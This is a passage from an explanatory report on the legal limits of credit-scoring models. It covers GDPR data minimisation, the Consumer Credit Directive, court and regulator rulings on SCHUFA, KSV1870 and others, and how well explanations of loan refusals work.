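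Selective review is hardest to defend when staff have nothing to check the model against. According to PPC Land, respondents to the Dutch consultation argued that meaningful intervention becomes impossible if an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. That argument is too pessimistic for a blocked payment, because an analyst who does not understand the network can still ask the customer whether the payment was genuine. It is more convincing for an account closure based on a pattern across thousands of transactions and other people's accounts. If the investigator can neither see the pattern nor test it with the customer, the bank would struggle to show that the investigator's approval was more than symbolic.

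## How much personal data a scoring model may use

The GDPR and the CCPA both limit personal data to what a purpose requires, so a lender may not be allowed to use all of the thousands of transactions a model could draw on. This limit is difficult to apply to a deep network, because its accuracy comes from many pieces of data that each contribute almost nothing. A model that uses so many transactions is also hard to explain and review.

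### The legal limits

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a company to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary".

The Consumer Credit Directive is more specific about loans. Article 18(3), in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires lenders to use information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances that is "necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit". A bank can therefore ask for more information from someone borrowing €50,000 over ten years than from someone paying for shoes in three instalments. The directive bans the use of sensitive data, such as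 health data, and excludes social networks as a source.

It also sets a minimum for the data used. Recital 55 says the information should include at least income and expenses, and Article 18(11) forbids assessments based exclusively on credit history. A lender that looked only at past repayments would break this rule even if those repayments predicted default well.

In California, § 7002 of the CPPA's regulations requires that a business's use of personal information be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed and compatible purpose. The original purpose must match what consumers reasonably expect. Those expectations depend partly on their relationship with the business and on how clearly it described the use. The business needs consumers' consent for any other use.

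Because the CCPA exempts most bank data, this test rarely affects an ordinary personal loan. It would apply to the fintech that used sales records and customer reviews to score a potter's business loan. If the fintech got the reviews from a marketplace where the potter sells her work, it would have to show that she could reasonably expect a lender to use them.

### Insolvency records and "nice to have" data

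On 7 December 2023, the day it ruled on SCHUFA's scores, the CJEU also ruled on how long SCHUFA could keep records of people discharged by a court from their remaining debts after insolvency. SCHUFA kept this information for three years, as the German credit agencies' code of conduct provided, while Germany's public insolvency register keeps it for six months.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that a private credit agency must delete its record of a discharge from debt once the public register's six-month retention period ends. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a discharge is supposed to let people re-enter economic life, yet agencies still count it against them. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold its own copy during those six months.

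The CJEU's decision did not depend on whether old insolvency records help to predict default. They may well do so, but useful data can still be unlawful to keep. The court relied on a retention period that the German legislature had already chosen, but no public register sets a similar limit for card payments or salary transfers, so lenders have to weigh the interests themselves.

The Dutch data protection authority weighed this in a case against Experian, a credit agency that sold scores to telecoms firms, online retailers and landlords. People had complained that companies demanded large deposits without mentioning the scores. DLA Piper's *Dutch DPA fines Experian €2.7m for breaches of the GDPR* (2025) reports that Experian had not clearly shown why some of its data were strictly necessary and not just "nice to have". Its long retention periods also counted against it. The authority relied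 on the rules about transparency and legal basis, not on Article 5(1)(c), but it asked the same question about necessity. Experian did not appeal. It had already stopped scoring Dutch consumers and said it would delete the database.

### Many weak signals

Credit agencies argue that good predictions need a lot of data. CRIF's *FAQs about self disclosure* compares scoring to weather forecasting and says that accurate predictions require "countless data points". Nubank's and Ant's results with transaction histories partly support this.

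Nobody can justify each data point in advance, because deleting any single event from an account's history would rarely change a transformer's estimate. Each event is unnecessary when considered alone, even if the events together improve the prediction. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when inputs overlap. If two fields record the same missed payment, the lender can drop either one without loss, but not both.

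Data minimisation would exclude almost nothing if a lender could define its purpose as predicting default as accurately as possible, because any input that helped even slightly would then be necessary. The decisions on SCHUFA and Experian count against defining the purpose this broadly. It is more workable for a lender to justify the categories of data it uses and the period they cover, for example two years of salary, rent and loan payments, and to show what each category adds.

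### Measuring what a model needs

Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, acknowledge that it is hard to know how little data a neural network needs. Researchers usually find out by removing data and measuring how far accuracy falls. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem:

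minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ) ≤ α

Here B marks which entries in the training data the company keeps, and ‖B‖₁ is how many it keeps. J measures a model's error on the original data, θ is the model trained on all the entries, and θ_B is the model trained only on the entries kept. The company chooses α, the largest increase in error it will accept.

Ganesh and colleagues tested several methods on records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. The best one gave this removal curve:

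| Share of the data kept | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 18.75% | 2% |
| 6.25% | 5% |

Removing the first 81% of the data lowered accuracy by 2%, and removing a further 12.5% lowered it by another 3%. Relative to the amount of data removed, the second cut reduced accuracy about ten times as much. The model was a logistic regression and did not predict default, so a deep credit model might lose accuracy at very different rates.

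The law does not give a value for α. The directive's proportionality test suggests that α should depend on the size of the loan. Suppose two years of account history would prevent one default in every 1,000 loans. If the loans are for €300, this saves the lender at most 30 cents per customer. If they are for €30,000, it saves up to €30. The intrusion is the same in both cases, so the lender has a much better argument for using the history when the loan is larger.

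A lender can also reduce data without deleting an input. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), lists options such as using fewer people's records, adding random noise and storing an age band in place of an exact age. Goldsteen and colleagues use the trained model to find out how coarse an input can be. If the network treats ages 41 and 44 alike, the lender needs only an age band that covers both.

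The evidence suggests that lenders often need only a few tabular inputs to score credit. Schwartz and colleagues found little improvement from using more than ten inputs on Lending Club's loans. In *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024), a machine-learning model restricted to the thirteen variables used in a credit bureau's model still outperformed the bureau's model, although neither separated good and bad borrowers well.

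In *CredWise* (2026), adding three inputs to fifteen raised the AUC from 69.9% to 72.0%, but this gain does not show that a lender should collect more data from applicants. The three inputs were the loan's interest rate, instalment and risk grade, and a lender normally sets the rate and grade after it has assessed the borrower.

Published tests on card fraud are even less informative. The method in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection* (2026) removed inputs with almost no loss, but on average less than one of 29. *EMA-FS* (2026), which aims to speed up the training of boosted trees, lost 3.6 percentage points of AUC when it kept 9 of 29 inputs and 11.8 points when it kept 21. Keeping more inputs should not make a model that much worse, so the method was probably unstable on this dataset. Both tests also appear to use public card data in which a bank replaced most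 of the original fields with mathematical mixtures of them, so dropping one mixture would not let the bank collect any less data.

SCHUFA's new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points. SCHUFA says the smaller number helps people calculate the score themselves, so here data minimisation and explanation support each other. But the agency still needs the other data for its older scores, so a shorter formula doesn't by itself mean that it stores less data. Some people also told vzbv that their scores had dropped markedly after the change, although they had not changed their behaviour.

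### How much each applicant has to disclose

A small change in average accuracy can mean a large change for a small group. Suppose that without data from account histories, a lender would misjudge an extra 0.5% of applicants. If all these mistakes affect the 5% of applicants with almost no credit history, the error rate in that group rises by ten percentage points.

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, therefore ask how much each person must disclose before the remaining data can no longer change the result. In their example, a lender approves a loan if

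job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0

where each value lies between −1 and 1 and the lender already knows the job. An applicant with a job value of 1 gets the loan without disclosing anything else, because the other two inputs can lower the total by at most 1. For an applicant with a job value of −0.9, the result is still open. If this person discloses a location value of 1, the total falls to −1.4. Even the highest income would raise it only to −0.9, so the lender can refuse without asking about income.

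On a credit dataset, many people did not need to disclose any of the inputs that the researchers treated as sensitive, and most needed to disclose at most two. An EU lender could not lawfully decide a consumer loan this way, because it has to consider income and expenses, and the decision would also be hard to justify to the applicant. The method is more useful for data beyond that minimum. For instance, a lender could request account histories only from people whose result was still uncertain. It would still need full records from earlier borrowers to train the model.

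Removing data also protects privacy less than one might expect. Ganesh and colleagues found that an attacker could often reconstruct missing values from the remaining ones, because facts about a person are correlated. A network can use the same correlations. An agency may delete a discharge record after six months, but the insolvency could still count against the person if a network has learned that several years without credit often follow an insolvency.

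### Sensitive data that a model can infer

Unlike Article 22(4) of the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive's ban on sensitive data has no exception for people who consent.

The CJEU interprets sensitive data broadly. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can disclose sensitive data, because readers can infer the person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, the restrictions apply to the whole set. By that reasoning, an account history with a single payment to a clinic could be sensitive data. A bank has to store the payment, but it would struggle to justify using it in a credit model.

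Banks can filter out many payments that reveal a customer's health or religion by using the category codes that card networks assign to merchants, which include codes for doctors and religious organisations. The codes don't identify medicine bought in a supermarket or a bank transfer to a therapist. Even with perfect filtering, a neural network might detect an illness from a drop in salary and a change in spending.

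A bank can check whether the vector that its network produces for each account contains information about an illness by training a simple model to predict the illness from that vector. If the predictions are much better than guesses, the vector contains such information. That does not prove that the illness affected any loan decision, and the bank can run the test only if it knows, for some customers, whether they were ill.

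Górski warns that apparently neutral data can also stand in for race or gender, and sees Article 18(3)'s focus on financial circumstances as a protection. That focus excludes some of the worst potential proxies, such as a person's online friends, but income and spending can be proxies too. vzbv has called for legal limits on data with no direct link to payment behaviour, and points to the use of address, age and gender.

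### Training on customer data and deleting it later

Revolut's customers supplied most of its training data, such as payments and app navigation, to use their accounts, not to help build a credit model. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, whether this reuse is compatible with the original purpose depends on factors including the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned. A bank has a reasonable argument for using loan repayments to predict defaults. The argument is weaker for app navigation, especially when the customer never asked for a loan.

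Navigation and device data are much easier to justify for fraud detection than for credit scoring, because they can show that a stranger is using the account. But if a firm adapts one network to both tasks, as Revolut does, and the credit version processes the same events, data justifiable only for fraud detection may affect who gets a loan. A European lender would be safer using separate inputs for each task, though it would lose part of the advantage of a shared network.

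In California, a business that intends to train automated decision-making technology on personal information must carry out a risk assessment even if it has not deployed the system, according to the National Law Review. JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations* adds that businesses must start sending annual summaries to the California Privacy Protection Agency in April 2028.

If a customer requests deletion after a network has been trained, erasing their records from the database leaves the network's weights unchanged. Staab and colleagues describe attacks that can reveal whether a person's data were in the training set, and others that recover whole records from a model. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract the customer's records from the network, erasing them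 from the database would probably not satisfy the request.

Retraining a network as large as Revolut's for each deletion request would be very expensive. It would cost less to divide the customers into, say, 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine the results. The firm would then have to retrain only one model to delete one customer's data. The saving is smaller when requests arrive together, since 20 requests from random customers would affect about 13 of the 20 groups. Each model also learns from less data, which may make it less accurate.

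Lenders can refuse to delete records that other laws require them to keep. Article 18(4) of the directive requires them to keep the information they used to assess a borrower, and EU capital rules require banks that use their own models for consumer loans to base default estimates on at least five years of data. These duties apply much more clearly to loan records than to data on how borrowers navigate an app.

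### When other duties require more data

Testing a model for discrimination often requires data that the model should not use. The Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million for processing childcare benefit applicants' dual nationality. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the tax authority should have deleted the information under the data minimisation principle. But deleting nationality does not stop a model from discriminating through other inputs, and a lender that does not know its applicants' nationalities cannot compare refusal rates across nationalities.

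The lender doesn't need this information about everyone. If it refuses 20% of one group and 25% of another, a sample of about 1,100 people from each would normally be enough to detect the difference. It could ask volunteers for it, keep their answers away from the staff who make loan decisions, and delete them after the test. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they take such precautions.

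Broad data collection also helps detect fraud, because a firm cannot know in advance which signals will reveal fraud, and a short, fixed list is easier to evade. This is a better argument for monitoring many signals than for storing them indefinitely. A payment firm could remove the oldest months from its histories one at a time to find how far back the data still help it catch fraud, and keep nothing older.

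### Alternative data for people with little credit history

Lenders' strongest argument for using more data is that it could help people with thin credit files, such as young adults and recent migrants. Traditional scorecards give higher scores for long repayment records, which these people cannot have. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) argues that alternative data, such as utility payments and online purchases, could give these people a usable record sooner. But it tests the idea on a synthetic dataset about Istanbul, which cannot show how well such data predict real people's defaults.

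Better evidence comes from a German online furniture shop, studied by the economists Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg, Ana Gombović and Manju Puri. Ten simple facts about a customer's visit, including the device type, email provider and time of day, predicted non-payment with an AUC of 69.6%, against 68.3% for a credit agency's score. Combining these facts with the score raised the AUC to 73.6%. Alternative data can clearly help predict non-payment, but an email provider is not a financial circumstance, so a European lender could hardly use it for a consumer loan under Article 18(3). Rent, utility bills and account transactions fit the directive much better.

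Better predictions benefit borrowers only if the loans help them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites research on mobile loans in Kenya, which 34% of eligible people took. The loans made households about six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income. This benefit is substantial, but credit agencies in Kenya had little information about most people. In Germany, where SCHUFA has a file on nearly every adult, fewer borrowers are likely to depend on alternative data.

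A lender could collect these data only from applicants it would otherwise refuse, and only if they agree. Most customers would then disclose nothing extra, and the people with the most to gain could still submit records of two years of rent payments. But if reliable payers usually share their records, the lender may start to treat a refusal to share as a sign of risk, and applicants would no longer have a free choice. To prevent this, the lender would have to use the extra data only to approve people and never count missing data against anyone.

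## What people receive when they use these rights

In the cases that have reached authorities and courts, people who asked why they had been turned down mostly received a list of their data and a general description of scoring. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, and Austrian and German rulings since then have repeatedly found such answers inadequate. Under these rulings, a person must first show that there was a decision to explain.

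### A refusal within one minute

In October 2023, a man in Austria applied online for electricity and gas. The supplier sent him a welcome email and, within a minute, a second message refusing him because of his credit standing. Its system had requested his RiskIndicator score from KSV1870, a credit agency. He said his score was 403. A later letter from the supplier suggests that it automatically refused anyone who scored 400 or more.

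He asked both companies for an explanation. The supplier denied that Article 22 applied and referred him to the agency's information. The agency sent him two letters. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), assessed them in September 2025.

| What he needed to know | What KSV1870 answered | The authority's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How the agency calculated the score | A list of variables that can enter the score | Does not explain the principles of the procedure |
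| How his data affected the result | Each variable can have a "positive, negative or neutral" effect | Trivial, since no other effect is conceivable |
| Which way particular variables count | Payment problems count against a person, property counts in their favour | Obvious to anyone |
| Where the data came from | The KSV1870 group; later, in the proceedings, public registers | Contradictory |
| Whether there was an automated decision | The scores can "support" a decision | Fails to disclose one, although the supplier relied decisively on the score |

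The agency could have given him a short, useful answer. If he missed the cut-off by only a few points, it could have told him which change in his data would have brought his score below 400.

After he threatened to sue over incorrect data, the agency also checked his score by hand and set a lower, better one. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, his estimated probability of payment problems fell by 44% without any obvious change in the underlying data. A list of variables cannot explain a drop of that size.

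The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper explanation. In terms an average person can understand, they must state which data entered the score, which mathematical and statistical principles the calculation follows, how each input influenced the result, and how the score could affect a contract. The requirement to explain each input's influence is closer to feature attribution than to a counterfactual, and it would be hard to meet for a network that processes thousands of transactions.

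The authority also banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. However, it accepted the supplier's own automated refusal as necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier receives at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority considered it economically unreasonable to check them by hand, which would take about 18 full-time employees at half an hour per application. At least one regulator therefore already interprets the contract exception almost as broadly as the Commission's proposed wording would allow.

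The man's right to contest the refusal did him little good. Nearly three months after refusing him, the supplier offered him a different, more expensive tariff, but by then he had signed with a competitor, also on worse terms. The authority nevertheless found that the supplier had respected his rights under Article 22(3). Both companies could appeal, which would normally suspend the orders against them.

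### What courts have ordered

The Austrian Federal Administrative Court set the same four-week deadline in May 2025, in a case that began with a complaint in December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that another credit agency had answered an access request with three pages, denied making automated decisions, and claimed to have no specific scores for the person. The proceedings revealed that the agency had sent companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit standing.

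The agency argued that its method was a trade secret, but the court rejected this argument because the agency did not identify the secret parts or submit them to the court, despite repeated requests. The court also objected that the agency had described its purposes only as providing credit and marketing information, without specifying which data served which purpose. The distinction matters in Austria because companies may use data from address publishers only for marketing.

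The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) had already warned Austrian agencies, in a March 2025 circular to their trade association, that a general description would probably not be enough and that the answer had to address the individual case.

German courts have gone into more detail. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) ruled on the case of a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of around €3,000. The banks refused her, mostly without giving reasons. The court examined 19 enquiries that companies had made about her over ten months. For each one, the credit agency (evidently SCHUFA, though the published text shortens its name) must disclose the score it sent, the data it used and what the score would have been without each item of data.

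The court based this method on the CJEU's suggestion about variations in a person's data. The court thought people could use such an answer to avoid behaviour that counts against them, but that a formula would be useless to them and valuable to the agency's rivals. The agency had already said it intended to give similar answers in future.

The method works well for the applicant with high card use and a recent change of address, because it gives the same figures as the notice based on counterfactuals. It also needs only one new calculation per item. But it can miss a reason when two items have the same effect. In the earlier example of the court judgment for debt and the insolvency record, leaving out either one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

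The Bayreuth court partly anticipated cases where several similar items make no difference individually. The agency must then combine them and state what the score would be without the whole group. It is unclear whether a debt judgment and an insolvency record are similar enough to be combined. A company that used a transformer would have to group most of the customer's transactions.

The woman also received €3,000 in damages for the feeling of powerlessness that the agency's secrecy had caused her. The court did not compensate her for the loans, because the banks might have refused her even if the agency had followed the rules. She lost on most of her other claims and had to pay three quarters of the costs.

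In November 2025, the Wiesbaden Administrative Court required an individual explanation of a SCHUFA score of 85.96%, in what appears to be OQ's own case. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court held that the data protection authority had to intervene but could choose how. OQ went to court after the authority rejected her complaint in 2020, so even a successful claim took more than five years.

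### Whether there was a decision to explain

Before 2025, national courts disagreed mainly about whether people should get general or individual explanations. Recent rulings mostly favour individual ones, and courts now disagree about the prior question of how someone proves that a score determined a decision.

In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling in favour of a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation. A mail-order company had queried his score in April 2019, and he made his request two years later. The lower court had sided with him because the agency's customers generally treat its scores as decisive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the mere possibility of harm was not enough, and that nobody had established that the mail-order company had made a specific decision about him, or what effect it had.

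This is a reasonable reading of a right that depends on Article 22, but it disadvantages people who do not know what happened. A shop that hides the option to pay by invoice from customers with low scores may never tell them they were refused it. They would first have to ask what the shop did with the score, and the shop may have deleted the record by then.

LG Bayreuth also requires people to show that a company turned them down, but it accepted the woman's own account of being turned down. It then presumed that the companies had relied heavily on the scores, since they had paid for them, and required the agency to prove otherwise. The agency replied that its contracts forbid customers to process scores automatically, but this did not convince the court because the agency offered no evidence of how its customers decide.

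PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* finds that German courts of first instance generally take a similarly broad view. In March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred from the score's commercial use and several bank letters that the score had clearly been decisive, though not necessarily the only reason. But other German courts dismissed comparable claims against credit agencies that year. An applicant therefore has reason to keep the refusal letter, particularly if it mentions a score.

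Some companies improve their answers only once a case is under way. In a case the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) decided in December 2025, the company had added to its answer and argued that nothing was left to dispute. The data protection authority replied that the longer answer was still inadequate, and the court did not accept that the addition had ended the case.

### Fines over refused cards and loans

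Regulators had punished poor explanations even before *Dun & Bradstreet*. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its algorithm had rejected a credit card application. The customer had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score, so he asked the bank for its reasons. The bank described its scoring in general terms but would not say why it considered him a poor risk. The commissioner found that the customer could not properly contest the refusal without knowing which data and criteria had counted against him. The bank had breached the GDPR's rules on transparency, on access to information about the logic behind a decision, and on the right to contest an automated decision. The commissioner reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breaches and changed its process.

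In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company for not adequately answering customers who asked why its software had refused their card applications. Several of these customers had good credit standing. The company's cooperation reduced the fine, which is about 0.06% of what the Dutch authority demanded from Uber, although that case was mainly about the lack of human review.

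Refused applicants can face a more basic problem when a loan is sold through an intermediary. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes two decisions the Italian data protection authority adopted on 7 October 2026. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, had applied through Poste for a Deutsche Bank loan. She complained that when the bank refused her, it entered her income and existing debts in a platform that colleagues at Poste could see.

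The authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 for breaching the duties of transparency and notice. Their contracts described each company as processing data for the other, but the authority found that both were controllers in their own right. Each should have named the other in its privacy notice as a recipient of her data. The bank has six months to revise its notice.

The decisions do not address whether the refusal was automated or whether the reasons were adequate. But the bank told the authority that applicants learn only the outcome, through Poste, and do not see any of the credit assessment. An applicant who does not know that the bank made the decision may ask the wrong company for an explanation.

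### What legal experts thought of four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, nine GDPR experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and completed a questionnaire about a fictitious loan refusal. The researchers also conducted six follow-up interviews. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, trained on German credit data.

Every expert saw a global SHAP plot, which shows how much each input matters across all customers. Each expert also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a local SHAP plot for the applicant, a pair of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

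| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Divided | Divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Divided | No or unsure | Divided |

Counterfactuals did best at helping customers contest a refusal, which gives Wachter and colleagues some support. But a small majority of six experts is weak evidence. One expert thought the explanation would mainly make a customer happy without helping anyone assess discrimination. Another wrote of LORE that "this is too difficult for a random bank consumer". Several wanted plain text instead of plots, so a well-written letter based on the same figures might have done better.

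The researchers showed each expert one applicant whom the model had rightly refused and one whom it had wrongly refused. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two cases. They said they cared about how the model worked, whatever the outcome. The result also fits Freiesleben and colleagues' argument that an explanation rarely shows whether a refusal was wrong.

The experts preferred DiCE for contesting a decision, but SHAP is more popular. By February 2024, programmers had downloaded the SHAP software 193 million times and DiCE 1.5 million times. Those figures cover every kind of use, so they do not show which explanations lenders send to customers.

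### Access requests and tests on applicants

The best-known attempt to collect credit agencies' answers is OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign from 2018. Its organisers, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, asked people to request their SCHUFA files and donate copies. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 of them and found people whom SCHUFA rated as an increased risk even though their files contained nothing negative. Such a person could receive all the stored data and still have no idea why the score was low. The donors were volunteers, so their files can't be used to estimate how common this was.

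Researchers have rarely tested explanations on the people who are supposed to use them. *The explanation dialogues* cites one survey in which only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested on human subjects, and another that found about 20% for explanation methods in general. These tests often measure whether people like an explanation, not whether they understand it. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation for loan refusals and other automated decisions, and found no style that people consistently judged fairest.

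In an online experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, participants read explanations of fictitious credit decisions and judged whether something had gone wrong, a skill that matters for contesting a decision. Their accuracy depended on both the type of explanation and the type of error, and more information did not always help. A lender therefore cannot assume that a longer notice is better, and should test its notices on ordinary customers after putting some deliberate mistakes in them.

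### How many people ask

The GDPR does not require companies to publish how many people request an explanation or what they receive, so there is no official total. Published cases are a poor substitute because they come only from people who persisted. Someone who received a plausible but false explanation may never have thought to complain.

Cost and delay keep many disputes out of court. A refused applicant normally needs a loan within weeks, but the cases above took years. The woman in Bayreuth had to pay most of the legal costs even though she partly won her case. Disputes over a phone contract or a few thousand euros tend to reach court only if the claimant is unusually persistent or has an organisation's support.

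None of the decisions described here concerns an explanation of a deep neural network. The agencies used scores with named variables and still failed to explain them properly, often because they denied that they had to. They were more unwilling than technically unable, so it remains unclear whether a cooperative bank could satisfy a court with an explanation of a transformer.

There is hardly any evidence yet of what people receive under the newer rights, because the Consumer Credit Directive's rules have applied for only a few weeks and Californians cannot yet demand an explanation under the ADMT rules.
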